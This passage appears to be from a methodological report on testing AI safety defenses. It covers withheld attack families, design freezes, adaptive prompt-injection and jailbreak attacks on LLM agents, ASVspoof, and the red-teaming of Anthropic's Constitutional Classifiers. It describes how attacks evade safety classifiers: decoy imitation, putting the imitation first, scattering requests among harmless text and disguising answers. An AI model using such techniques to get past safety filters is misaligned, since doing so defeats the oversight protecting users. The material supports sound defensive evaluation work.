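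A closed condition is impractical for a defense that needs a capable language model. Checking for overlap is also difficult because developers seldom publish their training data. The practical substitute is to record the base model's training cutoff and test on unpublished attacks written after that date.

### Testing again after a failure

When designers change a defense in response to an attack that got through, the attack's family becomes a training family, whether they add examples, adjust a threshold or patch the system after a red team (people or programs assigned to make it fail) reports a weakness. If they then test on the same family, the new score measures how well the repair worked.

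*A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) tested a system that automates such repairs. A filter checks incoming prompts, a language model checks the replies, and whenever the reply checker finds a harmful reply, another model writes a new rule for the filter. Over five trials with 520 attack prompts each, the system wrote about 240 rules per trial and 0.27% of attacks succeeded. The filter stopped 68.5% of attacks that had not been used to write the rules, and the reply checker caught enough of the rest that the whole system did no worse than before. Someone who looked only at the success rate would credit the rules with protection that came largely from the reply checker, which was there from the start.

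A score that keeps rising over rounds on the same attacks is a warning sign, especially if it drops when testers bring in new ones. To prevent the leak, testers can limit how many times designers see results, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did when they allowed 20 looks. They also mention a technique that adds random noise to each accuracy before designers see it, so that small differences reveal little. The most dependable remedy is to keep an untouched cluster in reserve for the test after a repair.

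### Freeze, custodian and registered plan

A design freeze is the point after which the defense, its settings and its thresholds may not change before the test. It should cover everything that can affect the score, including instructions to the model, the code that prepares inputs and the rule for counting a success. Designers can publish a digital fingerprint of the frozen files so others can confirm that nothing changed. If a bug forces a change, the designers have to freeze again, and any attack family whose results they have seen no longer counts as withheld.

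A custodian is a person or team, separate from the designers, who keeps the withheld attacks. The custodian receives the frozen defense, runs the test, logs every run and returns only the results agreed in advance. If the custodian returned individual failures before the last test, the designers could use them to patch the defense against the withheld family. This protects against designers tuning on the withheld set, but they may still have read about the attacks, and a base model may have trained on them.

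A registered test plan is a dated document, written before the test, that lists the withheld clusters, the criteria for success, the false-alarm rate and the number of attacks the testers will run. It should also state what result the designers expect and what result would count against them. Plans often need to change, which does little harm if readers can see the changes. The designers should disclose what changed, when, which results they had already seen and how the original analysis came out.

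### A study that withheld branches of its attack grammar

Kanwat's October 2026 study uses several of these safeguards and reports where they failed. It examines safety classifiers, which judge whether text is harmful before an application acts on it. The attacks imitate the classifier's own input format so that it judges a harmless decoy instead of the harmful request.

He generated the attacks from a grammar whose choices, such as labeling style, language, position and number of imitated sections, combine to produce 654 forms. He then withheld every family that used any of four labeling styles, a language other than English or Spanish, or at least three imitated sections. He trained Shieldstral, an open model from Mistral AI, on the remaining families, teaching it to rate a whole text at least as harmful as the original classifier rates its most harmful part.

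He compared this with two defenses that need no training. One flags any text that matches a fixed list of patterns, and the other cuts the text at the same patterns and scores each piece. The table gives the percentage of attacks that got through, among harmful items that each version flags when there is no attack:

| Defense | Training families, standard decoys | Withheld families, standard decoys | Withheld families, withheld decoys |
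|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9 | 85.1 | 75.0 |
| Fixed pattern list | 0.0 | 24.5 | 23.2 |
| Scoring each piece | 0.0 | 24.6 | 23.4 |
| Trained classifier (two runs) | 1.0–1.8 | 1.2–2.0 | 0.8–1.6 |
| Trained classifier with special boundary markers | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The pattern list stopped every training attack but missed 23.2% of the withheld ones. All its misses on withheld families with withheld decoys came from two families with non-English labels. Kanwat notes that a longer list would catch both, so the miss rate measures only how well the list anticipated the attacker's labels. A designer who had seen those two families could have added their labels and reported no misses, without making the list better at catching labels in other languages.

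The defenses also differed in how often they flagged harmless text. The list flagged 58.6% of harmless formatted text, while the trained classifier flagged 5.0%. On harmless text that contained the same kind of imitation with a harmless decoy, the list flagged 87.5% and the trained classifier flagged 0.7%.

The withheld families were still fairly close to the training families. They differ in labels, language and number of sections but share one mechanism, so by the standards of the previous section they form a single cluster. The rule also left out position. All the sampled test attacks put the imitation after the harmful request, and only 162 of 10,000 attacked training examples put it before. A program that Kanwat let search for attacks using the classifier's scores got past the trained classifier on 47 of 50 items, 34 of them by putting the imitation first. On 26 of the 47, a search that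 used only harmless text also succeeded, so imitation was not the classifier's only weakness.

The defense had mixed results on another model. In a single run on Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, training cut the success rate of withheld attack families from 82.0% to 2.5%. But it raised the false alarm rate from 2.4% to 22.5% on harmless text containing an imitation.

Kanwat froze one plan before his main attack experiment and another before any run on the defense's test data, and he lists four deviations from the second. The most important came after a first round of test results, in which the withheld families had used the same decoys as the training families. He then divided the decoys between training and testing, added both untrained defenses and the search program, and cut the number of training runs. He therefore chose the design behind the table's last column and the comparison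 with the pattern list after seeing test results.

These changes made the test harder, and the added search defeated the defense, so they are unlikely to have made the defense look stronger than it was. Changing the decoys made little difference, and the new ones got past the trained classifier slightly less often than the old ones. But Kanwat retrained the classifier under a revised recipe after seeing how the first version performed on the withheld families, so those families were no longer fully withheld. He also had no custodian, because he wrote the attacks, the defense and the withholding rule himself.

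Registering the predictions in advance made the failures visible. Of 23 listed items, he reports 11 as confirmed and four as refuted. One test was invalid because the decoy he had registered as harmful scored only 0.03 out of 1 for harm. He had predicted that the version with boundary markers would stay within 0.01 of the original classifier's AUROC on ordinary text. The measured drop was 0.010, but the uncertainty ranged from a drop of 0.041 to a gain of 0.021, so he counted the prediction as not confirmed.

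### ASVspoof

ASVspoof is the best-documented competition that hides attack types from entrants. Entrants build detectors for fake speech, which in the main task is meant to fool systems that identify people by voice. The organizers act as custodians, giving entrants examples of some attacks and scoring the detectors on recordings that include others.

Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues (2019), in *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances*, describe the first edition, in 2015. The organizers used ten programs to make fake speech. Five supplied the training and tuning data, and the other five appeared only in the evaluation. Entrants received the evaluation recordings without labels, returned a score for each recording by a deadline, and got the answers afterward. Sixteen teams submitted a main entry. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where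 a detector misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags of genuine recordings. These are the rates for the top five systems, in percent:

| System | Five known attacks | Five unknown attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.408 | 2.013 |
| B | 0.008 | 3.922 |
| C | 0.058 | 4.998 |
| D | 0.003 | 5.231 |
| E | 0.041 | 5.347 |

On average, the five systems had an error rate of 0.10% on known attacks and 4.30% on unknown ones. System D was the best on known attacks, so anyone choosing on those alone would have picked it, but it ranked fourth on unknown attacks. System A was the worst on known attacks and the best on unknown ones.

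The unknown attacks varied in how hard they were to detect, which the average hides. *Spoofing Detection Goes Noisy* (2016) found that the attack made with the speech synthesizer MaryTTS was by far the hardest to detect and largely determined the average, possibly because MaryTTS does not use a vocoder, a component that builds the sound wave from a compact description of speech. Most of the other programs used the same vocoder. *Using Deep Learning for Detecting Spoofing Attacks on Speech Signals* (2015) reports a detector that caught most unknown attacks but had error rates of 31.7% on MaryTTS and 26.8% on one other. If detectors had mainly learned the traces of the shared vocoder, the five unknown attacks contained fewer than five new families.

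*ASVspoof 2019* (Todisco, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes six known and 11 unknown attacks in the part of the challenge covering synthetic and converted speech. The evaluation used all 11 unknown attacks and two of the known ones. Of 48 teams, 27 beat the better of the organizers' two baselines, which had an error rate of 8.09%. The best team had an error rate of 0.22%, and the runner-up 1.86%.

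In *ASVspoof 2019*, Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021) then divided the evaluation attacks by how much they shared with the training attacks. The top five systems detected wholly new attacks about as well as known ones. They were much less consistent on attacks that combined a familiar component with a new one, and a single attack accounts for most of that difference. On a measure that combines the errors of the detector and the voice-identification system, the best entry did over six times worse on this attack than it did overall. Nautsch and colleagues suggest that the wholly new attacks may leave traces similar to the known ones, or that there may be something peculiar about the partly familiar ones. Either way, an attack that looks close to the training data can be harder to detect than one that looks far from it, so testers need to check clusters by experiment.

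The 2019 rules blocked several leaks. Entrants could not use outside speech data, could submit only a few sets of scores, and had to score each recording without using any other. The organizers also hid a second test in the part of the competition about replayed recordings. Most of that data was simulated, but it included 2,160 real replays and 540 genuine recordings that did not count toward the ranking. On the real recordings, the organizers' baseline did better than all the top systems. The entrants had built detectors that worked on new simulated replays, but they had trained them only on simulated data.

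ASVspoof 5 used eight attacks for training, eight different ones for tuning and 16 others for evaluation. According to Wang and colleagues, the organizers trained stand-in detectors on attacks from one group of contributors, and a second group then tuned its own attacks against those detectors. The organizers did not give entrants the data or procedures for building the attacks.

No attack appears in more than one set, but many are related. The eight training attacks come from four algorithms. Seven of the 16 evaluation attacks modify or extend a system in the tuning set, and an eighth uses the same algorithm as one of the tuning attacks. Entrants therefore had examples of attacks closely related to at least half the evaluation attacks while they tuned their detectors.

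Secrecy can also make results harder to reproduce, and *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) lists the partly undisclosed attack methods of ASVspoof 5 as a limitation for this reason. Publishing the attacks after the competition solves that problem, but they can then no longer serve as withheld attacks. MaryTTS, the hardest unknown attack of 2015, was also one of the 16 evaluation attacks in ASVspoof 5, and by then entrants had had nine years in which they could read about how to detect it.

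## Testing with attackers who know the defense

Kanwat's trained classifier stopped almost all attacks from the withheld families but usually failed against a program that searched for attacks using the classifier's scores. The two results test different claims. Withholding attacks stops designers from fitting the defense to them, but it doesn't test what happens when attackers adapt their attacks to the defense, as they can once it is in use. Static attacks from a withheld family therefore test only the second of the four claims, about families that played no part in the design, and not the third, about attackers who study the defense.

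Attacks can be both withheld and adaptive, like the optimized fog in Kang and colleagues' tests. Such attacks are less common in tests of AI agents, which use a language model to act through tools such as email or a browser. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agents' security use a fixed attack strategy.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) compares fixed and adapted prompt injections on seven agents and 1,024 tasks. The researchers started from an existing injection for each task and let the attacker revise it for up to 64 attempts. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent, and the revised ones on 30.66% to 95.41%. The fixed test also ranked some agents wrongly. The original injections succeeded least often against GPT-5.5, on 0.49% of tasks, compared with 2.05% against Sonnet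 5. After revision, they succeeded on 65.23% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 30.66% against Sonnet 5.

Some of this increase could come from trying 64 times instead of once. If the original injection succeeds with probability p on each independent try, 64 tries succeed on at most 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴ of tasks. For GPT-5.5 that is about 27%, so revising the attacks must have helped. But for a Gemini model whose original rate was 4.00%, it is about 93%, so repeated tries alone could account for nearly all of the 93.55% the researchers measured. To measure how much the attacker gains by learning, testers need a control attacker that gets as many tries but learns nothing from them.

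### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers assume that attackers know how a system works, a rule called Kerckhoffs's principle after the cryptographer who published it in 1883. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply it to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They say designers can't reasonably expect to keep a defense's algorithm secret, even when attackers have no access to the model's internals.

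Designers may still keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key. Carlini and colleagues require that designers can easily replace the secret if it leaks and that attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn anew for each input meet both conditions. Adding the same random vector to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

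Nasr and colleagues measured how much attackers gained from knowing the design of MELON, a defense for agents. MELON runs the agent a second time on a hidden substitute task and raises an alarm if both runs take the same actions. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% with the full design, so secrecy helped, but not enough to rely on.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026) test agents with *AutoPI*, an attack program that they give the user's task and many attempts. They point out that real attackers rarely know so much about their target and risk discovery each time they fail, so the results don't estimate everyday risk. Testers make such generous assumptions because a defense that holds against a strong attacker who knows everything should also hold against one who knows less, while the reverse doesn't follow.

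### Stating what the attacker wants, knows and can do

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, the claim that a defense works is either impossible to refute or refutable by almost any experiment. The threat model also determines what counts as a break. If designers claim robustness only to image changes up to a certain size, an attack that makes larger changes shows that the defense is of limited use but doesn't refute the claim.

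Testers should state the attacker's goal precisely, since it can greatly change the result. In *BrowseSafe++*, revised attacks against GPT-5.5 succeeded on 81.43% of tasks where the attacker only wanted to influence the agent's answer, but on 28.52% of tasks where the attacker needed the agent to change something in an application.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- Attackers with access to internals can read the model's parameters and activations and compute gradients. This is often called white-box access.
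- Attackers with access to output scores can send any input and see the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs.
- Attackers with text-only access see just the final reply or label.

Extra access should never hurt an attacker, who can ignore it. But gradient-based attacks are still unreliable on language models, and Nasr and colleagues generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Testers who can read a model's internals should therefore run text-only attacks as well.

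Testers should tell attackers how the defense works, whatever level of access the attackers have. *AttriGuard* (2026) gives a clear example of a threat model for an agent defense. The attacker wants the agent to carry out a planted task while it works on the user's request. The attacker receives a written description of the defense and a summary of its visible behavior, such as which actions it blocked, but can't see the model's internal states. The attacker gets at most 200 tries per test case.

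Researchers disagree about limits on attackers' effort. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) opposes limits on computing power, because a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives competing attacks the same number of queries, because queries cost money and repeated suspicious ones can expose the attacker. A cap on computing power makes little sense when the aim is to find out whether anyone can break a defense. A cap on queries is reasonable if the deployed system detects and blocks persistent attackers, and comparisons between attacks need equal budgets in any case. Damianakis and Psounis compare attackers at equal compute instead of equal attempts, because an attempt can take much more compute with one method than with another.

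### Using several kinds of search, and people

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks on language models as a loop in which the attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores how well each one worked, selects the most promising and updates how it generates the next candidates. The attacker can be a gradient method, a model trained by reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search or a person.

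One attack method is rarely enough to test a defense. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented 13 defenses for image classifiers whose designers had already attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly counters that conclusion with a program that assembles attacks from the components of earlier ones. On 10 of the 24 defenses tested, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than the standard tool, and it did about as well or better on the others. Such a program saves a lot of work, but it may still fail against a defense that requires a new idea.

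Skilled people also find attacks that programs miss. Nasr and colleagues compared the two on a subset of scenarios, and automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants collectively succeeded every time. The people had the advantage of numbers, with more than 500 entrants. But the organizers didn't tell them that a defense might be present, although the researchers recommend giving human attackers details of the defenses.

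A search can also succeed often while trying few kinds of attack. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker with 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently did not pursue it far enough. Damianakis and Psounis also cite a comparison in which a search that refined what already worked had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that kept trying new things had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81. Testers should therefore report which techniques they tried and which worked, along with the success rate.

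### Checking the successes

Automated attackers optimize a score, and sometimes they raise it without defeating the defense. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a target phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. The higher score was not evidence about the defense, so the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand.

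Automated judges can also miss attacks that succeeded. *APort Vault* (2026), which tests agents that make payments, measures success by the actions the agent carried out. It also used a panel of two language models as judges, and one of them missed 35.6% of the confirmed outcomes. Relying on that judge would have made the defense look stronger than it was. Testers should measure success by what the system did where possible. If they need a judge, they should check a sample of the attacks it marked as failed as well as those it marked as successful.

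### Reporting success as a function of effort

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting two curves for image classifiers, one of attack success rate against the size of the permitted change and one of attack success rate against the number of steps or queries. For language models, the natural counterpart is success rate plotted against the number of attempts. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which ran experiments on agent hijacking, likewise concluded that evaluations need to be adaptive and that repeated attempts may give more realistic results.

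*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 21 scenarios that shows how much the number of attempts matters. In each scenario, a language model performs a task and reads some text that the attacker controls. For example, one model assesses vendors from questionnaires, and the attacker, who writes one of the answers, wins if a particular vendor scores at least 70. Eleven scenarios involve instructions or false claims planted in the model's material, and six involve leaks of private data. The others cover unsafe output, unapproved software and the extraction of hidden instructions.

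Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as attacker and as defender. Every pairing played each scenario five times, for a total of 945 battles of up to 15 rounds. The attacker saw its earlier attempts and the defender's replies, while the defender began each round with no memory of the last. Jain and colleagues then scored the same battles as if they had stopped earlier. The table gives the percentage of battles the attacker had won by each point:

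| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 | 11.4 |

Anyone who scored only the first round would have concluded that these models almost never fail. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so the 11.4% these attackers achieved in 15 tries is not an upper limit. The 15-round cap also affects the ranking. Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 at rounds 3, 5 and 10 and slightly better at round 15, although the final difference could easily be due to chance.

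Jain and colleagues also ran a control, missing from *BrowseSafe++*, in which attackers could not see their earlier attempts. On three scenarios, these attackers won none of 36 battles, while attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 with the same 15 tries. At least on those scenarios, attackers therefore succeeded by learning from the defender's replies.

The totals also depend on the scoring rule. Jain and colleagues counted 108 wins under their main rule and 152 under a broader one that looked for forbidden text anywhere in the output, though some of the extra cases were models repeating text the attacker had supplied. An earlier version of their abstract gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds, and the later version gives 7.9% to 16.8%. Differences of this size are small compared with the gap between one round and 15.

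### Checking for a failed attack

When an attack fails, the cause may be a strong defense, a weak attack or a bug. Carlini and colleagues list checks that help tell these apart:

- Give the attacker more freedom. Success should never fall when the attacker may make larger changes, and with unlimited changes to an image it should reach 100%.
- Double the number of steps. If success rises, the attack had not finished.
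- Compare levels of access. An attack that uses the model's internals should beat one that doesn't. If it loses, the defense is probably disrupting the gradients without removing the weakness.
- Attack a similar system without the defense, or one that the testers have broken on purpose. An attack that fails there is itself at fault.
- If the defense uses randomness, fix it to a single value and try again. If the attack still fails, it probably isn't working properly.

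Such checks would catch a problem in the experiments by Jain and colleagues. Attackers won 57.4% of battles against defenders with no memory of earlier rounds and 31.5% against defenders with memory, but in the second condition the attacker's instructions wrongly described a defender without memory. When the researchers corrected the instructions, the attacker's success rate fell to 14.8%. Accurate information should not make an attacker worse, so the new instructions were probably poor, and 14.8% understates the risk.

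An attack's success rate can stop rising even when more successful attacks are possible. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) tested several attacks on text classifiers with a larger budget. Some leveled off while others kept finding new successes against the same models, so the plateaus came from limits in the attacks. Testers should look for a plateau in several different kinds of attack before attributing it to the defense.

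*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test of whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate a defense, for a common type of image classifier. The test could have exposed weak evaluations of 11 of 13 peer-reviewed defenses that later fell to stronger attacks. An attack that fails the test will most likely make the defense look stronger than it is, but passing does not prove that an attack is strong.

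Bugs can also make an attack look stronger than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) warns that adaptive evaluations contain errors, and describes a procedure in which the changes to an image could grow to k times the usual limit after k stages. Such an attack would appear to succeed because it went outside the threat model.

### When two teams disagree

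Critics can object that an adaptive test has no natural stopping point. A tester can always search longer or hire a better attacker, so the result depends on the attacker's skill as well as the defense. Jain and colleagues' results support this. Against the same defenders in the same scenarios, Opus 4.6 won 16.8% of its battles as attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 12.1% and GPT-5.4 won 5.4%. A team that had used only GPT-5.4 would have reported about a third of the success rate that a team using Opus 4.6 would have found. Similarly, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defenses whose designers had run adaptive tests and believed that the defenses held.

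A frozen defense is broken if even one team breaks it within the threat model, so averaging that team's result with those of teams that failed would make no sense. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as broken if any attack succeeds on it. When Jain and colleagues pooled the three attackers this way, they found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker did, using three times as many battles.

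Failure to break a defense is informative only in proportion to the effort behind it. Its value depends on how likely the team was to succeed against a weak defense. Let q be the probability, before the test, that the defense is weak, and let p be the chance that this team would break it if it were. After a failed attack, the probability that the defense is weak is:

P(weak | not broken) = q(1 − p) / (1 − qp)

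Suppose q, the probability that the defense is weak before the test, is 50%, and the team fails to break it. If the team would break only a fifth of weak defenses, the probability falls to 44%, so the test provides almost no evidence that the defense is strong. If the team would break nine tenths of them, it falls to 9%. Testers can roughly estimate p, the share of weak defenses the team would break, by setting the same team and programs against defenses that others have already broken, as Carlini and colleagues suggest for any new attack. The estimate will probably be too high, because the attackers may have read how those defenses were broken.

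Hours and queries also measure effort imperfectly. The general search against Gemini 3.8 Flash had 150 attempts per scenario, and more attempts of the same kind might not have found the weakness that a single technique exposed. Extra effort makes a failed attack more informative mainly when that effort goes into different methods.

Testers can set when an adaptive test ends by writing a stopping rule into the registered plan. The rule might require that at least two dissimilar automated attack methods stop improving and that skilled people spend a stated number of days attacking the defense. These thresholds are matters of judgment, but stating them lets readers judge how strong the evidence from a failed attack is. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also specifies in its protocol how to interpret either outcome. If defenses that check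 an agent's actions keep attack success near zero against a strong, optimized attack, that is evidence that they improve on earlier defenses. If they fail, their reported scores were not measuring security.

The results should include the number of attempts and turns, the model version, how testers validated the judge, and how often the defense refused harmless requests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists all of these as required.

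### What a withheld-family test still adds

Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use. That is fair if the aim is to find the worst case, but testing on withheld attack families serves other purposes.

Adaptive tests make it hard to compare defenses because each defense faces its own attack, and some attacks may be stronger than others. Nasr and colleagues caution that their results for 12 defenses are not necessarily comparable with each other. For a fair comparison, *AgentSecBench* (2026) runs every defense on the same tasks with the same attacks.

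Testers can't compare defenses fairly by saving the attacks that worked against one and running them on the rest. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of inputs against all three models. The sequences succeeded in 67.2% of trials against the model they came from and in only 11.8% against the other two. In a test built from one model's successful attacks, that model would look much worse than the others simply because attackers had studied it. A withheld family that nobody tuned to any of the defenses avoids this bias, although it may still work better against some defenses than others.

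A fixed set of attacks is also easier to repeat. Another laboratory can rerun it, and designers can run it on each new version to check whether anything has become worse, as long as they don't use the results to tune the defense. Results will still vary between runs, as the 67.2% shows, because language models don't always give the same reply to the same input. With an attacker who starts again each time, the attacks may also differ.

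Running a fixed set also takes much less compute. Jain and colleagues used about 26,000 model calls for 945 adaptive battles and about 3,900 for 558 replay trials. Human attackers add their own time and pay. The savings are smaller when testers have to rebuild the defense for every withheld family, and retraining a large language model could take more compute than the adaptive attack.

A withheld-family test also shows how widely a defense works better than an adaptive attack does. An adaptive attacker can stop after finding one reliable weakness, so the attack success rate may be near 100% both for a defense with a single gap and for one with gaps everywhere. Results on several withheld clusters would distinguish the two. This helps designers decide whether to repair or abandon a defense, and it matters to anyone whose attackers mostly reuse attacks they found elsewhere.

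## Deciding when to red-team

A red team can look for weaknesses that the designers then repair, or it can measure how well a finished defense holds. Once the designers have repaired the defense against an attack family, that family is no longer withheld and can't be used to measure the finished defense. Testers therefore have to decide in advance which findings the designers will see, and when.

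### Four times to attack

| When | What a finding can still change | What a clean result shows | What the team loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| During design | Anything, including the basic approach | Little, because the defense will change | Every family the red team reports becomes a known one |
| After the design freeze | The decision to release, delay or start again | How the finished defense handles attacks it hasn't met | The tested families, if the designers go back and repair |
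| Just before release | Thresholds, extra filters, who gets access | How the complete product holds up | Time, since a serious finding may delay the launch |
| After release | A hosted system, but not copies people have downloaded | That nobody has reported a break so far | The chance to fix a weakness before anyone exploits it |

Red-teaming during design leaves designers the most room to act on the results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first tried to filter out jailbreaks by instructing a language model to act as the filter, and outside organizations and individuals attacked that version. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains that the company then trained dedicated filters, partly because training lets designers correct weaknesses systematically. Even if the outside attackers had found nothing, their result would have applied to a filter that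 Anthropic didn't go on to use.

Only a test run after the design is frozen can support the claim that a defense works on withheld attack families. If the red team also knows how the defense works, the same test can support the claim that it works against attackers who study it. If the red team finds a weakness at this stage, the designers can either accept the result or reopen the design.

A test just before release can also catch errors in the software around the defense, which a test of the defense alone would miss. During Anthropic's first public bounty, one reported attack seemed to defeat the filters completely. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an implementation error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (fragments of words) after the filter had flagged a reply.

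After release, more people attack the system than any developer could hire to test it. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. An absence of reported jailbreaks after release may therefore mean only that the people who found them didn't report them.

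The newspaper Business Standard reported in November 2026 that developers increasingly test throughout development instead of relying on one assessment before launch, and that they do much of that testing in-house. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it also means that by launch, designers have probably seen most of the attack families their own red team can think of.

### What a repair uses up

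Suppose 60% of attacks from one family get past a filter. The designers add examples from that family to the training data, and the success rate falls to 3%. Users are safer, but the 60% is still the better guide to how the filter would handle an unfamiliar family, unless the added training made it more robust in general. To find out whether it did, the designers have to test the filter on a different family.

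The custodian of the withheld attacks can hand over every finding after the final test is on record and before the system is released, so withholding attacks need not leave known holes in the released system. The drawback is that the designers learn late about weaknesses that would have been easier to fix early. Sharing every attack from the start avoids this delay, but then nobody can measure how the defense handles an unfamiliar attack until a real attacker uses one.

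Repairing a filter to catch one attack family may also make it flag more harmless text or miss more attacks from another family. After any repair, testers should rerun the harmless inputs and the older attacks as well as the family that prompted the repair.

### Constitutional Classifiers, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic has red-teamed successive versions of one defense, Constitutional Classifiers, and published the hours and outcomes, which show the trade-off in practice. The classifiers are filters that check what users send and what the model replies. They are trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Their main aim is to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field.

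Sharma and colleagues ran a two-month bounty program for the prototype. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. They received a description of the system, and for most of the program they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. The program paid out $95,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, but warn that the estimate may be too high because participants reported their own hours.

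None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions. Sharma and colleagues think many of those scores came from long or loosely related answers that satisfied the grading rules without being very useful. The programmer Simon Willison criticized the goal of getting answers to all ten questions, because a jailbreak that works on only some of them would still reveal a worrying gap.

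The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have released it. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller models, new thresholds and a different list of rules. This version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. For the paper, they tested it on automated jailbreak attempts rather than with a human red team. These included 5,681 attempts that used techniques not used to vary the training data. The guarded model refused over 95% of these held-out attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded one. However, some attacks in the wider collection came from red-teaming earlier prototypes, and the researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in that collection. The version people might use therefore had a weaker test than the prototype, which human red-teamers had attacked for thousands of hours.

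From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a guarded Claude model. According to its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post that shares the paper's title, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline universal one. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

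If the demonstration had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported a clean result. The company announced prizes on the third day, which may have attracted stronger attackers or kept them trying. An automated grader also told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker wouldn't know without trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic left the filters unchanged throughout, so all 339 people attacked the same defense. Patching the filters each day might have prevented the later breaks, but it would have been unclear which version of the defense the final figures described.

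Anthropic said it would use the findings to improve later versions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested the previous generation further and found that two kinds of attack evaded it. One scattered a request among harmless material, and the other disguised the answer so that it looked innocent without the question. They responded with a filter that reads the reply together with the prompt, then made the system cheaper in two more redesigns. Each version faced its own red team. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

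| Version | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Filter that reads prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Cheap filter first, stronger filter on what it flags | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The redesign targeted two known kinds of attack, so stopping those attacks shows that the repair worked. The new red teams could try other attacks, so their failures are better evidence of how well the defense handles those. Participants found four jailbreaks that got the previous generation to answer every question, after 27 hours on average. They found one against the filter that reads both sides of the conversation, after 100 hours.

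The production version's result is weaker evidence than it looks. Its red team found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries and an estimated 1,736 hours. If that version were no better than the one before it, the team would have found about 1.7 on average, and one or none almost half the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, the chance of finding so few would be about 12%. These figures treat the discoveries as independent. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and payments partway through the series.

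A bounty can miss weaknesses that better-equipped people could find. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that got the version with two filters in sequence to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The production version could also have weaknesses that the bounty missed.

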